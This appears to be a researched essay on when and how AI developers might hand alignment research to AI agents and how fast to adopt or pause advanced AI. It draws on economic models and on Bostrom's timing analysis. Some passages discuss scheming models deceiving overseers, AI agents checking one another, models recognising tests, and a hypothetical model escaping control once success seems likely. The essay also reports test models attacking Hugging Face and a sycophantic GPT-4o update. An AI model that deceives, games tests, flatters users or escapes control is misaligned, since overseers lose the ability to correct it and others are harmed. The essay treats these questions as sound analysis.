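He expects capability to be fairly easy to judge. Experts can talk to the agents, and staff can work with them for several months. Researchers could also remove all 2024 AI safety research from an agent's training data and see whether the agent rediscovers the results.

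Trust is harder to establish, and he offers four arguments that developers could combine:

- The agents are roughly aligned and will stay that way until the task is finished.
- The agents check one another so closely that they can't get around the safeguards, even if they are misaligned.
- AI systems have already done so much research under human supervision on whether to hand over that more of it would hardly change the answer.
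- The agents have incentives to behave at least as safely as people would.

He would much rather rely on the first. He agrees with critics that a system of AI agents controlling one another is fragile, and recommends it only as an extra layer of defence.

Comparing the safety of AI agents with that of human staff ignores whether the decision can be reversed. A developer that keeps human oversight this month can still hand over to AI agents next month, but it may not be able to go back once it has done so. An AI system that looks slightly safer than human researchers is therefore not good enough if the developer could soon learn much more about it. The comparison also assumes that the work will go ahead either way, when the safest choice may be not to build the next system yet. Clymer says he isn't estimating the absolute risk.

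Greenblatt similarly requires the systems to match top human experts in safety research and judgement, and to stay aligned through the equivalent of decades of human work. He hopes the first systems will be good enough to make their successors wiser and more aligned, a condition he calls the "Basin of Good Deference". He is fairly confident that something like it exists, but admits that nobody really knows how good a system must be to reach it.

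One objection is that human experts disagree strongly about AI safety, so an AI system with their level of judgement could easily be wrong. Greenblatt replies that experiments could help resolve many of these disagreements, and that AI systems would supply enough labour to pursue many approaches at once. He thinks poor judgement might make the work five times slower without ruining it. He also points out that human researchers doing the same work would disagree just as much.

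### Can people check research they couldn't do themselves?

Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the main objection to Clymer in a comment on Clymer's post. He argued that developers can train an AI system to solve problems when they can recognise a correct solution. If they can't tell good alignment research from bad, they will train the system to produce research they like.

For example, he imagines that in 2020 the funder Open Philanthropy wants an AI system to tell it what is wrong with its belief that AGI will arrive around 2050. The system can learn only from the funder's own writing and its judges' verdicts. If the judges always give the prize to essays that play down the risk, the system will learn to do the same.

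Clymer replies that the system should learn how careful people change their minds, not which opinions they currently hold. He describes a simulation of Yudkowsky that can do three months of good work and then helps build one that can do six months, and so on up to decades. Each version has to judge only a slightly more capable one, so a sudden change for the worse would probably mean the new version was deceiving it. Clymer believes people can learn to detect or prevent such deception, and that doing so is the main problem they need to solve.

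Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could train even the first simulation without it becoming dangerous. Another commenter asks what developers would do once they detected deception, since training it away might only hide it. Clymer suggests using one detection method to check whether training against another had worked. The commenter accepts that researchers can make some progress this way, but only if they constantly ask whether they are fooling themselves.

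Another commenter objects that several researchers with three months each can't always do what one researcher can do in six, because some work has to happen in sequence. The commenter says the research organisation Ought tried roughly this approach years ago and it failed. Clymer concedes that the method in his example is probably very inefficient. He expects developers to train AI systems mainly on tasks with checkable answers, then briefly on tasks that are harder to judge. His answer to Yudkowsky therefore depends on whether good behaviour on the first kind of task carries over to the second, which nobody has yet shown for systems at this level.

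Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), tries to reduce how much people have to take on trust. His goal is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI system that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. He would automate empirical research first, because experiments give people better feedback, and then use the results to help with conceptual research, which is harder to check. He sees three main dangers: people may be unable to evaluate the work, the systems may be scheming, and there may not be enough time or other resources.

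A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that even this may not be enough. Companies can measure progress in AI capabilities by objective results such as revenue, but they must rely on fallible human judgement to tell whether a system is aligned. Researchers can also usually recover from a failure in capability research and try again. If alignment research is inherently harder to automate, more effort won't remove that disadvantage. Carlsmith's order of work would still show people how much of the research they could safely hand over before they handed over the rest.

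Greenblatt relies on tests too, but expects them to be difficult. People can't run the full project as a trial, because it might involve hundreds of thousands of AI systems working for months, and some of the work, such as building smarter AI, is itself dangerous. They would have to test smaller projects and hope the results carried over to the full one. He expects this to be "a huge mess" if developers have only a few months.

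### Handing over early or late

Greenblatt would hand work over to AI systems only slightly above the minimum level of capability, rather than keep making them more capable until they are extremely good at alignment research. He argues that weaker systems are less likely to be scheming, easier to oversee and less able to seize power. These systems could later hand over to a smarter one, after taking a long time to study whether they should.

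He worries that developers will put off handing work to AI systems because it frightens them more than building stronger models does, even though it is less dangerous. But he would welcome slowing everything down to prepare properly.

Greenblatt's plan needs a period in which AI systems are good enough to take over safety research but not yet overwhelmingly powerful. That period may not exist. If the work requires systems that learn from as few examples as the best human experts do, those systems could become far superhuman by studying much more material. Greenblatt doubts that the work requires this, but he isn't confident, and he has no particular solution if it does.

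If the handover starts well, Greenblatt thinks the systems have perhaps a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of about a month over outside threats. The overall chance could be much lower, because he assumes for most of his essay that developers have already dealt with scheming separately. If the chance of a good start were only 70%, and success were impossible without one, a 90% chance after a good start would mean 63% overall.

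The systems would also have to spend enough of their effort on safety. Greenblatt thinks the research needed to keep a handover safe might be negligible compared with the research needed to reach the same level of capability, or ten times as much. In a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development on safety, according to Mint, or about 12% where AI systems were driving the work. Business Today adds that Anthropic considers these estimates conservative, and that some safety research needs people more than computers. Even so, if safety needed as much effort as capabilities, a company would have to change its priorities greatly.

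### How far companies have gone

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The company examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. Claude "leads" at level 4, where it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, where Claude at least collaborates closely with people. None was at level 5, where AI works with no human involvement.

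Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings and acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. It also says the industry has no standard method for such measurements. The 26% figure measures who does the work but not how carefully people check it, so a supervisor who reads every line and one who glances at the summary would both count as supervising.

An earlier assessment of the risk, in Anthropic's February risk report, relied partly on a staff survey. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report's conclusion about automated research and found it inadequately supported. METR considered the survey weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before automating it completely.

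In September 2026, OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have a fully fledged automated AI researcher, also under human supervision, by March 2028.

A company can judge AI systems better while its staff still do research themselves. Suppose it gives AI agents a research question that its staff have already worked on but not published. The agents do all the engineering and write up a convincing answer, but the staff reject it because they know which parts of the question are hard.

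One such trial would catch this failure, though it wouldn't show how often the agents fail. A company whose staff had stopped doing this kind of research might accept the same answer.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that companies and outside organisations track several other signs of a handover, including how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert their instructions. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026), reports that they will have roughly the same access to systems and data as employees. These evaluators could provide evidence that doesn't come from Claude, as long as they don't rely on Claude to interpret it.

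## Does waiting teach more than going ahead?

In the example of the developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, waiting for a perfect test was worth 63 and publishing at once was worth 10. The example assumed that the developer could run the test while keeping the weights private. If the danger would show up only after publication, the developer would learn nothing by waiting, and waiting would be worth 3.

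The case for waiting depends on how people learn about a technology's dangers. They can learn by doing, which means building or using more of the technology, or by waiting, which means keeping its scale fixed as time passes while, for example, researchers keep studying existing models. Learning by doing can cause irreversible harm, while learning by waiting delays the technology's benefits.

### When time alone reveals the danger

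In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) asked how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology that might turn out to be harmful. In their model, each of many sectors can use either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. With probability μ, the new technology will at some point cause a disaster, which arrives at random at a rate of λ per year. From then on, it does harm in every sector that uses it, and the harm increases with its capability. Each of those sectors has a probability η of being unable to switch back.

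Their main result depends on the assumption that society learns equally fast however many sectors use the technology. Each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that none is coming, even if nobody used the technology that year. The probability of a disaster falls according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Acemoglu and Lensman make this assumption for simplicity, but they consider it reasonable because people can often recognise how a technology might be misused before it is widespread.

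A sector should switch to the new technology once

yearly gain from using it > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck with it after a disaster

Waiting lowers the estimated probability of a disaster without exposing anyone to the danger, so it is best to adopt the technology gradually. Sectors where it could do little harm should go first, and the others should follow as that probability falls. If every sector could always switch back, there would be no reason to wait, and each should switch as soon as the new technology was more productive than the old one.

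Acemoglu and Lensman's 2023 working paper of the same title includes a numerical example. The probability of a disaster starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half the sectors can't switch back after adopting the new technology, and the harm is between one and five times that technology's output. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years. Their formula implies that no sector should switch for the first 18 years, by which time the probability of a disaster has fallen to about 9%. Fewer than a third of sectors should have switched after 30 years, and more than three quarters after 40.

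If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement delays full adoption for two reasons. A technology that improves faster does more damage to anyone who is stuck with it, and more of its benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses a smaller share of them. In the example, the first sectors should still adopt the faster-improving technology after about 9 years instead of 18, because it becomes worth having sooner. Its adoption falls behind that of the slower-improving technology only from about year 22.

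The forty-year figure is an illustration, not a forecast for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society survives the disaster and can respond to it, and they acknowledge that existential risk may need different treatment. They say in the working paper's conclusion that early adoption might in practice help society learn, a possibility their model excludes.

### When only use reveals the danger

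Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption. A planner chooses how widely people use AI in each of two periods. Use brings a benefit b, but harmful AI also does damage d, which is larger than b. If the AI is harmful, the chance that the planner finds out during the first period equals the share of possible use that the planner allows, so it rises from zero with no use to one with full use.

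If the planner can withdraw the AI later, they should allow full use from the start as long as the probability of harm is below

(1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

where δ is the weight the planner gives to the second period. Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 4 and both periods count equally. A planner who could learn nothing should allow use only if harm is less than 25% likely. Learning by doing raises that limit to 40%. If harm is 30% likely, for instance, the first period loses 0.2 on average, but in the 70% of cases where the AI is safe the planner goes on to gain 1 in the second period. The total is 0.5, so it is worth finding out.

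The table uses the same figures to compare the two kinds of learning. In the last two rows, harm comes to light as time passes, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, but only in half of cases. Gans calls this kind of learning "lab learning".

| What reveals harm, and whether the planner can withdraw the AI | Best first-period use if harm is 20% likely | Best first-period use if harm is 27% likely |
|---|---|---|
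| Nothing | 100% | 0% |
| Use; withdrawal possible | 100% | 100% |
| Use; withdrawal impossible | 67% | 45% |
| Time; withdrawal possible | 100% | 0% |
| Time; withdrawal impossible | 0% | 0% |

When using an AI reveals whether it is harmful but the planner can't withdraw it, the prospect of learning makes an optimistic planner more cautious and a pessimistic one bolder. A planner who sees a 20% chance of harm would allow full use if there were nothing to learn, but holds back a third when learning is possible, to avoid being stuck with a harmful system everywhere. At a 27% chance, the planner would otherwise allow no use, but allows nearly half to find out whether the AI is harmful. If harm becomes apparent over time rather than through use, both planners should wait.

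Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman about how much of what society needs to know about AI will emerge only through use. That is a question of fact, so Gans doesn't refute their argument. The version Gans published in 2025 keeps the conclusion that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption.

Gans thinks learning in the lab works well when the lab resembles the real world, as it often does for drugs and building materials. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to a technology. For example, a new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but affect society once everyone uses it. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people discover harms while they can still limit them.

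This advice suits the harms Gans mainly has in mind, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, but it suits catastrophes much less well. If the damage were 100 instead of 4, the planner should allow use only if the chance of harm were below about 2%, even if they could withdraw the AI afterwards. If the damage were extinction, there would be no second period in which to use what anyone had learned.

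People also learn slowly about rare disasters. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, ten years without a disaster lower its estimated probability only from 20% to 13%. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) describe a firm that sees no disasters and stays just optimistic enough to continue, although a regulator with the same beliefs would stop because society would suffer more of the harm or receive less of the gain than the firm would. They call this "weak optimism" and show that some policies, such as a simple tax on development, can leave society arbitrarily badly off in the worst case. To prevent this, they propose a hard limit on how far the firm can go.

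### Learning in both ways at once

Koh and Sanguanmoo later combined the two kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026). They describe a grid with time along the bottom and the level of the technology up the side. The level can mean how far a firm has developed the technology or how widely it has deployed it. Each point represents what people would know if the technology had reached that level by that date.

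People never know less after moving to a more capable model or spending more time with one. But nobody can say in general whether they know more after a short time with a very capable model or a long time with a weaker one, because people learn different things from each. Someone who had spent a week with the capable model and two years with the weaker one might still miss a side effect that appears only after two years with the capable model.

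New information can also change the meaning of old evidence. For example, a model's good test results become less reassuring if researchers later discover that such models can recognise when somebody is testing them. Mathematicians who study similar grids often assume that this kind of dependence doesn't occur, but Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for it.

Under the irreversibility constraint, the technology's path across the grid can stay level or go up, but it can never come down. If society dislikes the level it has reached, it can stop there but can't go back. The constraint is realistic for knowledge of how to build a powerful model, but too strict for a chatbot that its developer can switch off.

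A firm chooses the path and a regulator sets the rules. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator. It is more willing to take risks, because it gains more than society if the technology is good or suffers less if it is bad. The regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn, or how far the firm's interests differ from society's.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps the technology's level at each date and leaves the firm free to act as it likes below that. The regulator adjusts the cap as it learns. To set the cap, it works out which path it would choose if it controlled the technology directly and had only its own information.

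Their first theorem is that this speed limit gives society the best possible worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm learns and however its interests differ from society's within the limits of the model. No rule could guarantee more, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and then the regulator can't do better than its own preferred path. With the speed limit, society never does worse than that on average. If the firm moves as fast as the limit allows, it follows the regulator's preferred path. If it goes slower, it has either seen something worrying or wants to keep the chance to stop if bad news arrives. Since the firm is keener than society to scale up, a reason good enough for the firm to hold back is good enough for society too.

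The second theorem shows that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have a reason to replace. Any other policy with the same guarantee must use the same cap and let the firm reach it without a net charge, so it can differ only by rewarding the firm for moving closer to the cap. Such a reward might encourage the firm to continue after bad news, so the regulator would do better to cancel it.

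These theorems establish the form of the policy but not how high the cap should be. A regulator should keep the cap low for now if it expects research on existing models to reveal the danger, and let it rise if it expects to learn mainly from larger models. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open who should set the cap and how to enforce it.

They do say that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 seems premature in hindsight, because stronger systems have not caused significant harm and continued scaling has taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Three years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence that the danger was small. If the risk had been 5% a year, the chance of three years without a catastrophe would still have been 86%.

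### Waiting, piloting or committing

In Tewari's model, a firm can deploy AI fully now, wait, or compromise by running a small pilot. Whether the pilot is better than full deployment depends on how much of AI's later progress an installed system can use. In one example, Tewari assumes that the best AI will on average be 1.8 times as good in the next period. If an installed system captures a fifth of that improvement, deploying now is worth −0.10, waiting 0.01 and a pilot 0.12. If it captures four fifths, deploying now is worth 0.36 and becomes the best choice.

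Faster progress can therefore be a reason for a firm to put off full deployment. Acemoglu and Lensman reach a similar conclusion for society, but the risk in their model is getting stuck with a harmful technology rather than an outdated one, as in Tewari's.

Tewari stresses that a pilot's value depends on how much of what staff learn remains useful afterward. They can apply skill in checking an AI system's work to the next model, but knowledge of one model's quirks may not transfer. He also advises firms to decide beforehand which results would lead them to deploy or abandon the system. Otherwise the pilot can go on indefinitely without informing a decision.

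This advice is about a firm's own profits. The firm in Tewari's model learns from its pilot how to use AI well, but not whether AI will harm anyone else. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) address the risk to society in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. They recommend that a regulator first decide whether a developer may release an algorithm immediately or must test it in a sandbox (a restricted trial). After a trial, the regulator decides from the results whether the developer should release the algorithm to the public or withdraw it.

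On Koh and Sanguanmoo's grid, a small, short pilot sits at a low level and an early date, so it can miss harms that appear only with many users or after a long time.

### What building a model can teach

Developers can learn a lot from building a model before anyone else uses it. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were testing unreleased models when they found weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet. They discovered this danger without releasing the models, but they might have missed it if they had spent the same period studying much weaker ones.

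For dangerous capabilities, building seems to teach more than waiting does, and deployment may add fairly little. But developers have to take the step before they can learn from it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates state risk, the danger of having a model in the world, from step risk, the danger of moving to a stronger one. Going more slowly spreads the same gain in capability over more months, but it makes the move safer only if researchers use the extra time to learn something that protects people from the stronger model.

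Even testing a model can be dangerous. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still in internal testing, so OpenAI learned something about them from an attack that harmed another company.

### What deployment can teach

Testers miss some dangers, which appear only when many people use a model. For example, the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 flattered users and validated their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

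In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that its usual tests had looked good before the release and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to go ahead. The public's reaction then made the problem obvious.

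The case mostly supports Gans. Within days, use revealed a problem that the tests had missed, and OpenAI could reverse the update because it hosted the model. The case also shows that a pilot can mislead when it measures the wrong thing, since people may enjoy flattery that is bad for them. But deployment mainly showed OpenAI that it should have had a test for flattery, which might have caught the problem before release. Some of the testers had already noticed something wrong.

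Other effects of deployment take longer to appear. OpenAI learned how attached some people were to GPT-4o only when it tried to remove the model, which had been ChatGPT's default for more than a year. A three-day trial could not have revealed that, however many people took part.

### What handing over work can teach

Gans assumes that people learn more as they use a technology more widely, but this may not hold when developers hand research over to AI systems. A developer has to give AI systems some research to find out how well they do it. But if they do all of it, the developer's staff may lose the skill to judge the results.

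Suppose that the chance of noticing a fault is proportional both to the share of the work that AI systems do, x, and to the share that people still do, 1 − x. The chance is then proportional to

x(1 − x)

which is zero if the AI systems do nothing and zero again if they do everything. It is highest when they do half. This is only a simple illustration, and the best share will vary, but it suggests that a partial handover could teach a developer more than either waiting or handing over everything. A developer also has more to learn from going ahead when the work has objective results, which people can check without doing such work themselves.

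### Does evidence from weaker models carry over?

During a pause, researchers can study only the models that already exist. What they learn will help with stronger models only if it carries over.

Gan's model assumes that safety knowledge accumulates and keeps reducing the danger of later models. In its main scenario, based on judgements by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, the final AI model's monthly risk would be about 57 times the permitted level, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. If a company devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the work would take about 17 months in total. If only half of what the researchers learned from early models applied to the final one, the same work would take about 34 months, which is more than the 30 months Gan allows for all of development.

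These figures are not measurements, and Gan points out that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces risk. If early knowledge loses its value, doing the research later, on stronger models, becomes more attractive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly argues that safety research is fastest once the real system exists. But later research does nothing to protect people from the models that came before it.

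Some evidence from weak models probably won't carry over to stronger ones. A weak model may behave well only because it can't do anything very harmful, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what a stronger model would do with a real opportunity. A stronger model may also be better at recognising tests and behaving well during them.

The usual reply is that progress will be gradual relative to inputs such as computing power, and Google DeepMind's plan relies on this. If so, results from today's models only have to apply to the next model, which will be similar, rather than to a superintelligence. Researchers can then test that next model and update their methods before building another.

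This is a strong reply when a model's behaviour also changes gradually. Developers can check how well evidence carries over by using the current model's test results to predict the next model's before they see them. If the predictions are usually right, developers have some reason to trust evidence from one model when they build the next. They still have to keep testing, because if 95% of their conclusions hold for each new model and they never update them, only about 60% will still hold after ten models.

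But a gradual increase in capability can cause a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose a misaligned model would try to escape its developers' control only if it had at least a 50% chance of success. Four successive models with chances of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% would all behave well, and the developers would grow more confident with each one. The next model, only slightly more capable, would try to escape and might succeed. An earlier model that overestimated its chances might try too soon and give people a warning, but developers can't count on that.

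For gradual progress to help, developers must also have time to learn from each model before they build the next. Progress that is gradual relative to inputs can still be fast. If researchers need three months to find a model's faults and a new model comes out every six weeks, their knowledge will always be about two models behind.

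## What does delay cost?

If researchers need three months to find a model's faults, developers can wait that long before building the next one. Meanwhile, people keep dying of diseases that more advanced AI might help cure, other dangers continue, and customers wait longer for better services. In the example about publishing a model's weights, delay reduced the possible gain by a tenth. Nobody has a comparable figure for advanced AI, and people disagree about whose losses to count.

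### Deaths and dangers during a pause

Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of the world's population. He expects superintelligence to cure all diseases and reverse ageing. If he is right, each year of delay could lead to tens of millions more deaths and prolong the suffering of many more people. New treatments would probably take years to reach everyone, but launching superintelligence a year later would still make them arrive a year later.

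A pause also prolongs state risk, both from dangers unrelated to AI, such as nuclear war, and from AI that already exists. Bostrom worries that systems just short of AGI could help people make new biological weapons or raise the stakes of a conflict enough to start a war. More advanced AI might help people defend themselves, so pausing at that stage could be particularly dangerous.

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down adds to state risk without reducing step risk. Gan calculates the increase for a company that cuts capability research from 50% to 7.7% of its computing power, and so reaches the same final capability after 30 months instead of 18. The company takes the same steps but spends longer with dangerous models, which raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

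### A rule for when to stop waiting

Damon Binder published a very simple model of this trade-off in 2021. Let m be the background hazard, the yearly risk of dying from something else before the launch of superintelligence. Let p(t) be the chance that a launch at time t ends in catastrophe. The chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is

e^(−mt) × (1 − p(t))

Waiting makes the first factor smaller and the second larger. To find the best time, take the logarithm and differentiate it:

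−m − p′(t) / (1 − p(t))

Here p′(t) is the rate at which p changes, which is negative while safety improves. The survival chance is highest when the whole expression equals zero, or

−p′(t) / (1 − p(t)) = m

So people should keep waiting as long as the yearly fall in p, divided by the chance that a launch would succeed, is greater than the background hazard.

Suppose p starts at 50% and falls at a continuous rate of 20% a year, which lowers it by about 18% of its value over each year. The best delay is then

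t = 5 × ln[0.5 × (m + 0.2) / m]

| Background hazard | Best delay | Risk at launch | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% a year | 7.5 years | 11% | 74% |
| 0.1% a year | 23 years | 0.5% | 97% |

The two hazards represent different possible losses. A person who can expect to live another 40 years faces an average risk of death of about 2.5% a year. The 0.1% could be the yearly risk that humanity dies out from causes other than AI. Someone who cares about individual lives should therefore launch much sooner than someone who cares only about the survival of the species.

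A ruler who expects to lose power or be killed soon might launch even sooner. A safety advance could therefore backfire. If it lowered the risk from 15% to 10%, a ruler with a personal hazard of 2.5% would stop waiting, even though humanity would be safer if the ruler waited another 15 years.

Binder's rule ignores the value of life before launch, because it counts only the chance of reaching a good outcome. Bostrom includes those earlier years. If m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one, people can expect to live for

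(1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t)) / m₁

more years. The first term is life before launch and the second is life after it. If safety improves at a continuous rate r, the best time to launch is when p has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If superintelligence would raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, the best delay in the example becomes 7.7 years instead of 7.5. If life expectancy would rise only to 60, the best delay is 13 years. The years before launch matter a lot only when the gain in life expectancy is modest.

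A constant death rate of 2.5% also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. The actual rate is 0.75%, less than a third of that, because most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. At 0.75%, Binder's rule gives a delay of about 13 years. The death rate of today's population would rise as people aged, so with these figures the best delay is between 7.5 and 13 years.

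### Surgery and the 97% threshold

Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery than Russian roulette, the comparison critics of AI development often make. A patient with severe heart disease has a small but growing chance of dying each day. An operation might kill the patient immediately, but if it succeeds it adds many healthy years. The patient could wait for a better surgeon, but might die first.

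He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he assumes people have 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes their yearly risk of death stays at about 0.07%, roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country today, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

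(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%.

The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year life expectancy. If successful AI raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the threshold would be 33%. The calculation also leaves out the possibility of waiting. The 97% figure applies when people must launch now or never, but hardly anyone faces that choice, because a society that can launch today can usually also launch next year. If the risk falls at a continuous 20% a year, people should launch immediately only if it is already below 11%, even with the full 1,400 years.

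Counting only life and death leaves out other bad outcomes. A misaligned AI might keep people alive in terrible conditions, or a small group might use an obedient AI to rule everyone else. Bostrom adds in a footnote that x could stand for the expected share of the population that dies. But the same arithmetic would then justify a launch certain to kill 97% of people, provided the rest lived for 1,400 years. Few people would accept that, which suggests average life expectancy alone can't settle the question.

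Bostrom finds that when waiting is possible, people should launch early if safety research is very slow or very fast. The table applies his formula to an initial risk of 50%.

| Continuous yearly fall in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.7 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.5 years | 19% |
| 20% | 7.7 years | 11% |
| 50% | 4.8 years | 5% |

When research is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, and when it is very fast, a short wait provides most of the benefit. In the model, even the 50% risk of extinction in the first row doesn't justify waiting, because other causes would kill people faster than research would make the launch safer.

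Bostrom then discounts later years by 3% a year, because many people care less about the distant future. In the 20% example, this lengthens the best delay from 7.7 years to 8.3. But if life after launch would also be twice as good, discounting shortens the best delay, to 5.8 years, because impatient people want the better life sooner. He also considers people who would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. They should wait somewhat longer, though the risk they should accept at launch is not dramatically lower.

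### Swift to harbour, slow to berth

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom divides the future into the period before anyone can deploy AGI and a possible pause after that. He expects moderate progress in the first period because researchers don't yet have the system they need to make safe. Once they have it, he expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, moderate progress for several years, and very slow progress after that.

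Binder's rule shows why this favours a short pause. Suppose the risk is 40% when AGI is ready and falls by 5 percentage points a month, or 60 points a year. Dividing that annual fall by the 60% chance of success gives 100%, far above an annual background hazard of 2.5%, so people should wait. If progress later slows to 1 point a year when the risk is 20%, the result is only 1.25%, so they should launch. If the background hazard were 0.1%, they should wait about another 46 years, assuming the risk keeps falling at the same proportional rate.

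For many of his scenarios, Bostrom finds that the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. He also finds that it can be worth hurrying to reach AGI before pausing, since the most productive safety research starts at that point. In one scenario where AGI would normally take five years, launching after only 1.3 years can be best.

This strategy requires developers to be able to pause between reaching AGI and launching it. Suppose they can either go slowly and launch after five years with a 20% risk, or hurry, reach AGI after two years, and pause for one more year to bring the risk down to 15%. If they fail to pause, they launch after two years with a 40% risk. With an annual background hazard of 2.5%, hurrying is better only if the pause is more than 62% likely to happen. With an annual hazard of 0.1%, it has to be more than 79% likely.

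The system must also be safe to study in the meantime, and the models that attacked Hugging Face during internal testing were not. Bostrom finds that a rise in the death rate once AGI is close shortens the best pause. Doubling the rate shortens it only modestly, but a greater danger would shorten it more.

Better medicine would lower the risk of dying while waiting for AGI. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, even without AGI, they could wait 50 years at the same risk of death as waiting less than ten today. Bostrom thinks this is more likely if AGI is still decades away.

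He also models a developer that doesn't know how dangerous its system is. The initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a new test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing a test equals the risk at that moment. Before any test, the average risk is 50%. Passing a test at that point would lower the average to about 20%, and failing it would raise the average to about 80%.

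Such a test can identify a terrible system but is poor at telling fairly good ones apart. A system with a 10% risk passes nine times out of ten, and one with a 20% risk passes eight. Even so, a developer does better by launching after good results and waiting after bad ones than by committing to any date in advance.

### Should only people alive today count?

All these calculations count only people who already exist, a restriction philosophers call a person-affecting view. An impersonal view also counts the people who will be born only if humanity survives, so extinction is a much greater loss on that view.

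The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to this restriction in *Full speed ahead!* He finds it especially striking because Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that the distant future matters enormously. He also criticises Bostrom for measuring people's well-being instead of asking what they want, which leaves out preferences such as Häggström's own concern for future generations. He suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey.

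His other main objection is about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, though he accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss the question of consent. Unlike a surgeon whose patient has chosen the operation, a company that launched superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, whether or not they had agreed to it.

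Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy. Häggström calls this a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which a writer makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. He fears that policymakers will take the bold claim literally.

Replying to other critics, Bostrom has said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct or that he endorses it overall. He thinks it could be one part of a more complicated morality, and that philosophers can usefully work out what each part implies. He has also pointed out that governments spend far more on present citizens than on future generations and care relatively little about people in other countries. By that standard, counting everyone alive today is already generous. He has also said that people's wish for their children to live well is a reason to wait, but that their wish for their parents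 to live well is a reason to hurry.

These replies justify studying the view, but they don't make it a good guide to policy. A government can care less about future people than present ones and still care whether future people exist. Even a little concern for them justifies a considerably longer wait. In the example with a 50% initial risk and 20% yearly progress, people who would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for later generations could wait about 16 years instead of 7.7, which would reduce the risk at launch from 11% to 2%.

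People alive today also have conflicting interests. In the same example, someone who can expect to live another 10 years should want a launch after about 2 years, while someone with 60 years left should prefer to wait almost 10 years. Bostrom notes that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would usually favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

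Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a much more cautious conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk of extinction, and might give up transformative AI altogether if the risk could not be removed. The planner would accept the risk only if people's well-being could keep rising without limit as they got richer. If well-being has a ceiling, a vastly richer world is only somewhat better than today's and can't make up for a serious risk of extinction.

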